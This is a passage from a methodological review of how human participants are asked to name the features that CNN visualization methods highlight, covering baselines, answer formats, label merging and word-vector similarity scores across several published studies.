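| Landscapes (deserts, wheat fields) | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Which computer method worked better depended on the type of image. For objects, participants made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI, but for indoor scenes they made far fewer with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, the difference was not statistically significant. When 32 participants later rated from 1 to 10 how well each visible part depicted its class, Grad-CAM scored 6.7 and XRAI 8.6 for objects, but Grad-CAM scored 7.2 and XRAI 4.5 for indoor scenes.

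Looking through the pictures, the researchers found that Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and hid the more recognizable top. In offices, XRAI often highlighted computer monitors, which looked like plain dark squares without their surroundings. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the dishes in dining rooms. A naming study with one method and one kind of photograph therefore cannot show that the method is interpretable in general.

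Hiding the surroundings, as Bianchi and colleagues did, can make some parts, such as the monitors, unrecognizable. To address this, researchers could ask for a name twice, first with the surroundings hidden and then with them visible. A change from "dark square" to "monitor" would show how much the answer depends on the rest of the photograph.

### Control conditions

If people saw photographs of cats without highlights and had to guess which part a network responds to, many would probably say "eyes". Müller and colleagues note that people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous features, even irrelevant ones. In a close-up of an animal's face, the eyes are often both central and conspicuous. A high count for "eye" therefore means little until researchers know how often people give that answer without highlights.

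Suppose 17 of 24 participants answer "eye" for a highlighted set. If 60% of people would also answer "eye" for the same photographs without highlights, the expected number is about 14, and the extra three could easily be due to chance. If only 20% would, the expected number is about five, and the highlights have clearly changed the answers.

A naming study needs three controls to find out where agreement comes from:

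1. *The same photographs without highlighting.* A separate group guesses which part the network responds to. The question has to be worded differently, because there are no lighter regions to ask about. The answers give a baseline for every label.
2. *Highlights in random places.* The researchers keep the size, shape and brightness of each highlight but move it to a random position on the animal. The highlights now fall on different parts in different photographs, so participants should answer that nothing recurs, and the form has to allow that answer. If most still say "eye", they are responding to the photographs instead of the highlights.
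3. *Random groups of filters.* The researchers draw as many feature maps as the real cluster contains, at random from the same layer, and produce the pictures in the same way. ResNet-18 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so with 11 clusters a typical group would have about 47. If people name the random groups just as consistently, the clustering has added nothing, even if the highlights are accurate.

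The 2023 study had none of these controls for its naming task. In its separate check of 200 pictures, the eyes or the area around them were among the leading labels for nine of the ten clusters with Ms-IV and six of the ten with LIME. The networks may have relied on eyes, or the people labelling the pictures may have favoured them, and a baseline would help to separate these explanations. Without one, the cluster that participants named "ear" for cats is probably more convincing than those they named "eye", because fewer people would mention ears unprompted.

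Later naming studies have mostly compared visualization methods with each other. In *Reasoning with trees*, participants always saw the plain photographs alongside the highlighted ones, so their answers provide no baseline. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) had 58 people describe computer-generated images of what a network had learned, and compared their own method with existing ones. Such comparisons can show which method works better, but not how often people would give the same names to pictures that contain no information about the network.

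Görgün and colleagues also gave participants a word and asked how well the image matched it. They warn that this task has the largest built-in bias, because participants learn from the word what the image should show. For the same reason, researchers running a naming study should keep class names and revealing file names off the pictures.

Borowski and colleagues did include a baseline without example photographs in their prediction task. Participants chose correctly about half the time without examples, as expected from guessing, and 92% of the time with them in the same experiment. Both conditions used the same kind of photographs as answer choices, so the difference must come from the examples.

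### Faults that are visible in the figures

Gaps in the cluster numbering in a paper's figures can reveal that participants saw only some of the clusters. The 2023 study found 11 clusters in ResNet-18 but showed participants only numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10. It found nine in VGG16, numbered from 0, and showed only 1 to 6. The paper gives no rule for choosing them, so readers cannot tell whether the others would have been harder to name.

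The choice of feature maps doesn't always matter much. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones, but that experiment had only ten participants and tested prediction rather than naming. Random selection is simple and avoids the question of whether the choice affected the results. The study in *CLIP-Dissect* used 200 random neurons per layer, or all of them in smaller layers.

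If the highlighted area is large in one picture and tiny in the next, the caption should say whether both used the same threshold. A researcher who adjusts the threshold until the highlight fits an ear has already chosen the name that participants were supposed to provide. Zhao and colleagues found that people preferred higher thresholds when a map covered too much and lower ones when it covered too little. Adjusting each picture by eye can therefore make poor maps look better than they are. A fixed threshold may suit some pictures badly, but it treats them all alike. Researchers can choose it using photographs that participants will not see, and report it.

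Finally, readers can try to name the highlighted regions themselves. If a bright patch covers both an eye and part of the muzzle, two participants can give different answers and both be right. Such overlap is likely when the animal is small in the photograph, because even a small patch then covers much of its face. Showing the animal larger or the patch smaller reduces the problem. If the patch still covers both parts, the form should let participants choose both.

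## Asking with fixed answers

Fixed answers are easy to count, and nobody has to merge synonyms, but participants can only choose answers the researchers thought of. Researchers use the four main formats to answer different questions.

| Format | What participants decide | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | Which option matches the highlighted area | Whether people pick the same option |
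| Asking first about a common concept | Whether the highlighted areas have anything in common | How many filters have a recognizable theme |
| Confirming a label | Whether a proposed name fits | Whether people accept a name from another person or a program |
| Rating clarity | How interpretable the pictures are, for example from 1 to 5 | Which pictures seem clearer, even if people have no word for what they show |

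### Choosing from a list

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues could count how many participants chose each of the 13 animal parts on their list, but not how many were right, because nobody knew in advance what the clusters responded to. If researchers know what a heatmap is meant to show, they can use a list to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, did this with models that link images and text. Given a word such as "dog", a heatmap marks the part of a photograph that the model associates with it. When two words have similar representations in the model, the heatmap for "cat" may highlight a dog. Their method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), removes what a word's representation shares with those of related words before drawing the heatmap.

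The researchers used 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects, and paired each photograph with three words, apparently two for objects in it and one for an absent object. Five heatmap methods, each with and without OSP, produced 1,500 heatmaps. The 200 participants, from 21 countries, did not see the words. For each heatmap, they chose which class the model was focusing on: one of two objects in the photograph, or "None of them". Each person judged 31 heatmaps, including an easy one to check attention, and the researchers excluded the 2% who got that one wrong. The other 30 judgments per person come to about four for each of the 1,500 heatmaps.

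Participants identified the right answer statistically significantly more often with OSP (F(1, 1950) = 149.8, p < 0.001), and the five heatmap methods also differed significantly. Participants rated their confidence before learning the correct answer and the quality of the heatmap afterwards, and both ratings were higher with OSP.

The three models were CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, and Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text. None is a CNN classifier, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to CNNs. Researchers could still use the same design with CNNs by drawing Grad-CAM maps of a photograph for "cat", "dog" and an absent class, and asking participants the same question. This question is easier than naming a part, because participants only have to see which of two separate objects is bright.

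*MorphoSHAP* (2026) used 150 ImageNet photographs. Its 43 participants saw a heatmap next to a masked version of the photograph and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure." They then saw the whole photograph with its correct class and picked the one or two heatmaps that explained it best. Showing the whole photograph first would have revealed the answer to the first question.

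A "Not sure" option reduces guessing, but people differ in how readily they use it. Suppose two participants each recognize 60 of 100 objects. One answers "Not sure" for the remaining 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses among four classes and scores about 70. Researchers should therefore report the share of "Not sure" answers alongside the share of correct ones.

### Asking first whether there is a common concept

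Anyone who asks people to choose from a list of parts assumes that there is a part to name. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) first asked whether there was a part, then asked for its name. They wanted to know how many CNN filters learn to respond to parts such as wheels and legs. Earlier researchers had suggested that filters do this after looking at only a few pictures.

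They studied the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a CNN they had trained further to detect objects. They paired each filter with each of 16 object classes, such as car, bird and cat, which made 4,096 questions. For each question, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that class to which the filter responded most strongly. Dark shading over each photograph was more transparent where the response was stronger, and a green square marked the peak.

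The annotator then decided whether the highlighted areas systematically covered the same concept, which meant at least seven of the ten images. There were five possible answers:

1. Yes, a semantic part, such as a wheel
2. Yes, background, such as grass
3. Yes, something else, such as the colour white
4. No
5. Not sure

After any of the "Yes" answers, the annotator typed a name for the concept. The researchers later rejected the "Not sure" cases.

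The seven-image rule gives annotators a common standard. Without it, one person might accept a filter that highlights a wheel in four images, while another might require all ten. The rule is also fairly strict, since only two of the ten clusters in the 2023 study's check of single pictures would have passed it with Ms-IV.

Two expert annotators each handled eight classes, plus one class from the other's half so that the researchers could compare their answers. On the shared questions, they chose the same one of the five answers 79% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether they typed the same names. It also makes their agreement look stronger than it was, because most answers were "No". Two people answering at random in the proportions found in the whole study would match about 66% of the time.

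On average, 7% of the filters, or 18 of 256, matched a semantic part of a given class. Another 3% matched the background, and 10% matched something else, most often a colour or texture but sometimes a piece of a part or several parts together. Most filters did not respond systematically to anything the annotators could identify.

These are averages over classes, so the share of filters that match a part in at least one class may be much higher than 7%. A wheel filter, for example, can match a part in photographs of cars and bicycles but not in photographs of sheep. Some filters also change their apparent meaning between classes. One responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in those of cows and paws in those of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that such a filter may respond to a more general pattern that people don't notice. The same could be true of the VGG16 cluster that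 participants in the 2023 study named "ear" for cats and "muzzle, eye" for dogs.

The researchers also tested the filters without human judges, using photographs in which the positions of 105 parts were already marked. They counted a part as learned if the best combination of filters detected it reasonably well. By this test the network had learned 34 parts, while the annotators found 59. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to the ten images, which show only a filter's strongest responses. The automatic test covered every photograph and penalized responses in the wrong place.

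Filters without a name can still affect the network's class scores. When the researchers switched off one filter at a time and measured the change in the class score, about nine filters per class accounted for much of the effect. Only 40% of these matched a semantic part, though that was far more than the 7% among all filters.

### Confirming a proposed label

In Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study, crowd workers typed a concept for a filter's 60 images and then marked the images that did not fit it. The share that did fit was the filter's precision. The researchers planted three images to which the filter had responded very negatively, and workers could not submit the form until they had marked all three as not fitting. About 60% of the filters in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers used only those filters when counting types of concept.

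Precision measures how well a label fits the images, but not whether other people would choose it. It also favours broad labels. If 40 of the 60 images show dogs and the rest show cats, "dog" has a precision of 67% and fails, while "animal" has 100% and passes.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a program to propose labels by matching each filter's strongest responses with concepts that had already been outlined. Mechanical Turk workers then tested the labels by looking at 15 highlighted images per filter and answering yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches.

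A yes rate means little unless we know how often people accept a good label, so the researchers also tested the human-written labels from the 2014 study. They kept only the filters where a first group of raters agreed with the human label, then asked a second group about those labels.

| Convolutional layer | Filters kept | Human labels accepted by second group | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
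| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The realistic maximum in the last layer was therefore about 91%, and the program's 71% looks better against that than against 100%. But the comparison leaves out the 62 filters in that layer whose human label the first group did not confirm. These filters were probably the hardest to name.

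Participants may also accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. For one filter in the fourth layer, the human label was "horizontal lines" and the program's was "crosswalk". Somebody looking at striped road crossings could reasonably say yes to both. A yes shows that a name fits the images, but another name may fit as well or better.

Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate on concepts chosen to be clear, such as "lizard", so ambiguous pictures are unlikely to be the cause. The simplest remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote, but this works badly for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of photographs and each rater is wrong 13% of the time. A majority vote of three raters counts a photograph as containing the concept whether two or all three say yes. If all three say yes, the probability that they are right is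 about 75%. If only two do, it is about 6%, because photographs without the concept are so much more common that most of these results come from two raters making the same mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate this probability from the votes, the error rate, and an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. They needed roughly a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. The correction matters less for the images that activate a filter most strongly, where the proposed concept is usually common, but it would matter in a study that also tested the label on random photographs.

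More recently, researchers have used language models to write the labels. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation to find the five VGG16 filters that mattered most to the prediction for each of eight ImageNet photographs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o example images for each filter, and it described what the images had in common. It then explained how this pattern appeared in the original photograph. Twenty-one volunteers judged the results.

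| Statement | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept describes a common pattern in the example images | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas in the original photograph | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 15% | 21% |

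For the eight filters ranked most important, one per photograph, 85% of answers agreed that the description identified the highlighted areas, compared with 52% to 58% for the filters ranked second to fifth.

Many of the descriptions were broad. One filter, labeled "circular holes or openings with a distinct rim", highlighted the eye in a photograph of a lizard. Another, labeled as wooden cylindrical objects in parallel, highlighted the French fries next to a cheeseburger. Such labels are hard to reject because many things are round or long and thin. GPT-4o also had instructions to look for an association if the concept was missing from the photograph. This may be why participants more often called the explanation reasonable than agreed that the description identified the highlighted areas.

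Kůr and colleagues take the 78% as confirmation that their system finds coherent visual features. But the system had proposed all the labels, so the figure does not show how many wrong labels the volunteers would also have accepted.

### Rating clarity

Some patterns are easy to see but hard to name, and a rating can capture these. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent collections of ten images were. *FaCT* describes a network that makes its decisions through a large set of learned concepts. Researchers can divide the network's output exactly into a contribution from each concept. The method also works for vision transformers, but the volunteers rated concepts from a CNN, DenseNet-121.

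The researchers drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and showed each with and without highlighting. They added 60 individual channels (roughly, single filters) from a comparison network. They divided the resulting 460 collections among ten groups of participants, so each person rated 46. Nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

The instructions included examples of what should count as interpretable, such as a simple visual pattern that is hard to put into words but easy to recognize. As a counterexample, the researchers used highlighted areas that were all black. The highlighting covered only part of the black area, so something besides the color must have mattered, even though "black" seems a reasonable name. Other naming studies could include an example like this in their instructions to show participants that they should also look at what is not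 highlighted.

Participants rated the concepts as much more interpretable than the individual channels. For early layers, highlighting raised the ratings by about half a point on average. However, the paper's figure compares only concepts whose average rating without highlighting was 2.5 or lower. Each collection had only about four raters, so some of these averages were probably low by chance and would have risen with a second set of raters even without highlighting. This selection may explain part of the half-point gain. The largest individual gains, 3 points for a background pattern and 2.5 for upward-facing curves, came from concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues selected because their ratings had risen most.

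The ratings did agree with an independent measure. The researchers used another network, DINOv2, to rank the collections by how similar their highlighted regions were. For late-layer concepts, this ranking correlated positively with each of the 38 participants' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them.

A high rating still doesn't show what the participant saw. Two people can both give the same collection a 5, one because of the wheels and the other because of the road. The question also combined two properties, "interpretable" and "consistent", that don't always occur together. Ten patches of the same grey blur are consistent but may mean nothing to anybody. Ratings are therefore better for comparing visualization methods than for finding out what a filter responds to.

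### Do lists make concepts look clearer than they are?

The main objection to a fixed list is that participants who see no pattern still have to choose something, and will probably choose the option nearest the bright area. Suppose 24 people look at a set of pictures and only 8 recognize a muzzle. If the other 16 divide evenly between "muzzle" and "eye", "muzzle" gets 16 votes, or 67% agreement, even though only a third of the participants recognized it.

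The existing results are consistent with this. In the 2023 study, none of the published options let participants answer that the pictures had nothing in common, and only one of the 24 cluster-animal combinations had no clear concept. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues allowed "No", and it was the most common answer. But they also tested single filters instead of clusters and used a stricter rule, so the difference cannot all come from the answer options. A direct test would show the same pictures to two randomly assigned groups and give only one group a "none" option. None of these studies did this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

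A list can also make a concept look less clear. If the right answer is missing, participants who all see the same thing may choose different options, and overlapping options, such as "muzzle" and "mouth", divide their answers. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators typed the names of 29 parts that were missing from the marked photographs, including the spokes and hub of a bicycle wheel. They also preferred "back" and "belly" to the collection's term "torso". Participants choosing from a list of that collection's terms could not have made these distinctions.

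Adding a "none" option deals with part of the problem, but "none" can mean several things. In Bilgiç and colleagues' study, "None of them" was the right answer if the heatmap was for an absent object. A participant could also have chosen it because the heatmap was too vague, and would then have been right for the wrong reason. A naming study should offer three separate answers:

- The highlighted areas have nothing in common.
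- They have something in common, but it is not on the list.
- I am not sure.

The researchers also have to keep the "not sure" answers in the total. If 12 of 24 people choose "muzzle", two choose "eye" and ten are not sure, the share for "muzzle" is 50%. Leaving out the ten would raise it to 86%.

Decoys show whether people are choosing carefully. When participants choose from a list, the decoys can be parts that are clearly visible but not highlighted, such as paws in a set of images where the ears are highlighted. Frequent votes for "paws" would suggest that participants are naming what they see in the photograph. When participants are asked to confirm a label, some filters can be shown with another filter's label. If people accept 78% of the real labels and 20% of the swapped ones, the real labels are informative. If they accept 65% of the swapped ones, most of the agreement comes from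 a general willingness to say yes. The swapped labels should be plausible for the photographs, because participants can reject "wheel" for a picture of a cat without looking at the highlighting.

A program can supply some of the answer options. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses another model to look for them in photographs. It keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. This filter would remove options that participants could hardly ever see, but the list would still be limited to the program's vocabulary.

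A free-text pilot study is a better way to find the words people use. A small group names the highlighted areas without a list, and the researchers turn the common answers into options for the main study. The pilot should include both computer experts and lay participants if the main study will compare them, since a list in one group's vocabulary could put the other at a disadvantage. The main study should use new participants, and its form should still have a text field for answers not on the list. If many people use that field for the same set of pictures, the list is missing an option.

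## Asking for participants' own words

When participants type their own labels, they can name things the researchers did not think of, and those who are unsure cannot just pick the closest option from a list. The drawback is that someone must then decide which labels count as the same answer. People who recognize the same part of a cat's face might type "muzzle", "Snout", "muzle" or "the nose area". The agreement a study reports depends heavily on how such labels are grouped.

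### Getting usable answers

Researchers usually ask for one or two words. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) asked for one word when testing ACE, their method for grouping similar image segments. For each of 15 questions, 30 participants saw four segments from one ACE group and four random segments from the same class, each next to its original photograph. Participants chose the more meaningful set and described it in a word. They chose the ACE group 95.6% of the time, so they could usually see that its segments belonged together before they had to name them.

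One-word answers are easy to count but may not capture everything a participant sees. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), 12 people labeled the 70 dimensions that best described how a CNN compares images. Some dimensions combined two properties, such as green and organic, and a participant limited to one word would have had to leave one out.

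Bianchi and colleagues collected labels through an online game. The 210 players, most of them computer engineering students, saw a photograph with everything hidden except the highlighted region. They guessed its class from a random selection of classes and could uncover more of the photograph up to five times, but lost points for doing so. Then they typed the features that had helped them guess. The game covered 1,954 pictures made from 50 photographs.

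The game led players to name what helped them guess the class, which is not always what the picture highlights. In one picture of a church, the highlight lay mostly on the sky, but the leading labels included "steeple" and "cross". The researchers also gave less weight to labels that came only from players who had guessed wrongly. This weighting makes sense for explaining a correct prediction, but it would distort a measure of agreement, because a player who mistakes a church for something else can still correctly identify the highlighted part as a roof.

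Some players said they did not know the names of the features they saw. A form can allow for this with an option such as "I can see what it is but don't know the word", followed by space for a description. Without that option, these participants leave the field empty, and their responses look the same as those from participants who saw nothing.

Careless answers are another problem. Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023), in *THINGSplus*, asked online workers to name the main object in 26,107 ordinary photographs. They flagged workers who answered all ten questions in under 1.1 seconds each, or who left comments such as "nice" or "good", which had accompanied poor work in the past. They barred workers from continuing after a second flag. They also removed individual bad answers, and kept about 90% of the 522,140 they had collected.

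### Cleaning and merging

Stoinski and colleagues cleaned the typed names in four steps:

1. Change plurals to singular and capitals to lower case, and remove articles, punctuation, comments and nonsense.
2. Correct spelling by hand, for example "ardvark" to "aardvark".
3. Choose one form for abbreviations and variants, such as "tv" and "television", or "yoyo" and "yo-yo".
4. In a separate version of the data, shorten specific answers to the object's standard name, for example "green acorn" to "acorn".

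Keeping a separate version for the last step matters even more in a naming study, because if a filter responds to green things, "green" is the informative part of "green acorn".

After cleaning the answers, researchers have to decide which words mean the same thing. Suppose 24 people describe a set of cat pictures and, after spelling correction, their answers are muzzle (7), nose (5), snout (4), face (3), mouth (2), eye (2) and "don't know" (1).

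| Merging rule | Answers in the largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical words only | muzzle | 7 of 24, or 29% |
| Synonyms | muzzle, snout | 11 of 24, or 46% |
| Synonyms and nearby parts | muzzle, snout, nose | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| Anything that includes or lies within the lower face | muzzle, snout, nose, mouth, face | 21 of 24, or 88% |

The same answers could therefore support a claim of weak or strong agreement. In a study by Ghorbani and colleagues, 19 of the 30 participants described one group of segments as "human" or "person", and eight wrote "face" or "head". The most common answer has a 63% share if these are counted as two answers and 90% if they are counted as one.

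In practice, two words can be treated as synonyms if one could replace the other without pointing to a different area of the picture. "Snout" can usually replace "muzzle", but "face" cannot replace "eye" because it also covers the nose and mouth. An eye is part of a face, so the two answers are compatible, but they may reflect different readings of the highlight. One participant may have looked at the brightest spot and the other at everything that was fairly bright. Researchers should count such answers as different in the main result. They can then report a second, looser figure that counts a part as matching the whole that contains it.

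Some words remain ambiguous even with this rule. A person who types "nose" for a cat may mean the small hairless tip or the whole muzzle. Asking participants to draw around the part they named would show which they meant, but it would make the task longer.

### Who should merge the answers

The people who developed the visualization have an interest in high agreement, so somebody else should merge the answers. Two people can work independently from an alphabetical list of all the answers, and a third can settle any differences. Stoinski and colleagues used this arrangement to assign objects to categories such as "tool" and "toy", but not for the typed names.

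The two people who merge the answers should not know which method produced a picture, which region it highlighted, or whether an answer came from a computer expert or a lay participant. The photographs without highlighting can give them the context they need to tell, for example, whether "trunk" refers to an elephant or a car.

Researchers can check the merged labels in three ways. They can report how often the two people who merged the words made the same decision. They can calculate agreement before and after merging and publish the list of merged words, so that readers can try a stricter rule. They can also show new participants a merged label with several sets of pictures and ask which set it describes. If most of them choose the right set for "muzzle", the merged label has kept the meaning of the original answers.

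Software can do the first round of grouping answers. Bianchi and colleagues separated the answers by guessed class and removed the class name, since a program might otherwise treat "ear of the dog" and "dog paws" as similar just because both mention a dog. Sentence-BERT, a language model, then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm grouped answers with similar numbers, and the program named each group after the word closest to the group's overall meaning.

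The program still kept "cross" apart from "crucifix", and "tower" from "steeple", even though each pair described the same thing in the picture. Bianchi and colleagues also mention "logo" and "brand", which have different meanings but may be used for the same mark. Whether those two words match depends on the picture, which the program did not have. People should therefore check its groups, especially those that decide which label comes first.

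### Answers in several languages

Bianchi and colleagues accepted answers in Italian and English and translated them with DeepL, a machine translation service, supplying the guessed class as context. The context helps with words that have unrelated meanings, but less with words for body parts that don't cover the same area in both languages. The Italian "muso" can mean an animal's muzzle, its snout or its whole face. The translation can use only one of these, so it may turn a broad answer into a narrow one.

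Merging synonyms within each language first is safer. A bilingual person can then match the groups across languages while looking at the plain photographs, and leave a word such as "muso" in its own group if it has no exact counterpart. Researchers should also report agreement separately for each language. If Italian speakers all write "muso" and English speakers variously write "muzzle", "snout" and "face", the Italian speakers will appear to agree more, even if both groups see the same thing.

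### Scoring answers without merging them

Some researchers avoid merging by calculating how similar the answers are in meaning. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, combined this with a matching task. They wanted to know which of three mathematical methods finds the most interpretable concepts in a CNN's last feature maps:

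- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) describes the responses as a sum of recurring patterns and does not allow negative amounts.
- Clustering assigns each position in the feature maps to the group it most resembles. The researchers used it to stand in for ACE.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the responses vary most, and allows negative amounts.

The researchers tested each of the three methods in three settings: the CNNs ResNet50 and Inception-V3 with ImageNet photographs, and ResNet50 with bird photographs. They randomly assigned 157 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to the nine resulting groups, about 17 per group. They excluded from the results anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the concepts correctly, the level expected from guessing.

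In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and, beside it, five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five highlighted photographs. Participants chose the candidate that matched, then described every candidate in one or two words. They practised on five photographs and completed 15 more. The researchers took the test photographs from the 10% that activated the concept most strongly, so that the concept, such as a dog's tail, would be visible in each one.

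The researchers chose free text because they thought that a list would make concepts look more interpretable than they are. To score the descriptions, they used GloVe, a collection of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the company a word keeps in a large body of text. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

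Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |*a*| is the length of the vector *a*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical words have a cosine of 1. The description similarity of a concept is the average cosine over all pairs of participants.

| Setting | Method | Correct matches | Description similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
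| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | Clustering | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | Clustering | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
| | Clustering | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

In the matching task, NMF was significantly better than PCA in every setting. With ResNet50 and ImageNet, participants matched almost twice as many concepts correctly with NMF. Description similarity was also higher with NMF, but the differences were significant only for birds, where the scores varied less within each group, and not for either ImageNet setting (p = 0.131 and p = 0.064).

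Participants' confidence was an even poorer guide. With ResNet50 and ImageNet, the group that saw PCA concepts was the most confident of the three but chose the wrong candidate more than 60% of the time.

### Why different answers can have similar vectors

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even when they refer to different things. For example, "ear" and "eye" both occur near words such as "head", "left" and "infection". The invented vectors below illustrate the effect. Real vectors are often longer, with 300 numbers, and their individual numbers don't have clear meanings as these do.

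| Word | Animal's head | Hearing | Sight | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| eye | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| snout | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| muzzle | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For "ear" and "eye", the sum of the products is 4 × 4 = 16, and each vector has a length of √20, so the similarity is 16/20 = 0.80. The similarity of "snout" and "muzzle" is lower, at 12/(4 × 5) = 0.60, because the single vector for "muzzle" also covers the muzzle of a gun.

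Suppose ten people describe a concept, and five answer "ear" and five "eye", two words with a similarity of 0.80. Of the 45 pairs of people, 20 gave the same word and 25 gave different ones, so the description similarity is (20 × 1 + 25 × 0.80)/45 = 0.89. If five answer "snout" and five "muzzle", the description similarity is only 0.78. The group that disagrees about the part therefore scores higher than the group that agrees on the part but uses two words for it.

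This problem is likely to be worst for neighbouring parts of the same animal, where naming studies need the most precision. The score is better at detecting larger differences, such as "ear" versus "grass". Unrelated answers also have no fixed score, so 0.59 is hard to interpret by itself.

### Similarity within and across concepts

A second score can provide the missing reference point. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues used a similar matching task to test their method, HU-MCD, against ACE and an earlier method, MCD. Participants could choose up to three candidates or none. They marked the candidates they recognized and described only those. The researchers calculated the similarity of descriptions of the same concept, as Zhang and colleagues had, and added a second score for the similarity of descriptions of different concepts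 from the same class.

Participants' descriptions of a good concept should be similar to each other and different from their descriptions of other concepts. If every participant describes every concept for the class "golden retriever" as "dog", the similarity score is 1 both within and across concepts. We can tell from these answers what is in the photographs, but not how the concepts differ.

Elisha and colleagues repeated the procedure with 58 participants to test ConEx. The table shows both studies, with the difference between the two similarity scores in the last column.

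| Study | Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognized | Similarity within | Similarity across | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD, 41 participants | HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| | ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| | MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| ConEx, 58 participants | ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
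| | MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

In the first study, MCD scored slightly better than ACE (0.41 versus 0.39), but participants' descriptions of the same MCD concept were hardly more alike than their descriptions of different MCD concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class were very similar, so participants could recognize each one but had trouble telling them apart.

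They also checked this without word vectors, by counting a concept as recognized only if the participant had not given the same description to another candidate in the same question. The share recognized fell from 50% to 38% for MCD, but only from 67% to 61% for HU-MCD. This count is easy to explain and would suit most naming studies, including those that merge synonyms first.

Both similarity scores leave out people who did not recognize a concept. If four of 20 participants recognize something and all write "wheel", the similarity within the concept is 1, although 16 people saw nothing they could name. Readers therefore also need the share of concepts recognized. The papers call the score within a concept "inner-concept" similarity and the score across concepts "intra-concept" similarity, terms that are easy to confuse.

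The ConEx results need some caution because Elisha and colleagues report p-values almost identical to those in the HU-MCD study, although the averages differ. For correct matches with ACE and MCD, for example, a gap of 24 percentage points in the ConEx study has a p-value of 0.028, while a gap of 12 points in the HU-MCD study has a p-value of 0.029. This could be a coincidence for one comparison, but it is surprising across the whole table, so the significance tests are a weak basis for conclusions.

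ConEx also has an advantage in any naming test because its concepts begin as written attributes, so they have names before participants see them. When participants describe these concepts consistently, this confirms that ConEx found what the words describe. It is weaker evidence that people could name patterns a network had learned without help from words.

### Grouping the pictures before naming them

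Participants in these studies described concepts that a computer had already put together. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, let people form the groups themselves. They used photographs of 12 bird species and a network that recognized the species. For each species, they trained a small additional network that reproduced the original network's score from only five features.

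They then made heatmaps for the smallest set of features that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for each photograph's score. This gave 1,502 heatmaps for 691 photographs. Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species together, without knowing which feature each came from. They sorted the heatmaps into groups that made sense to them, named the groups, and left out anything unclear. Their instructions were not to make groups for only one or two images.

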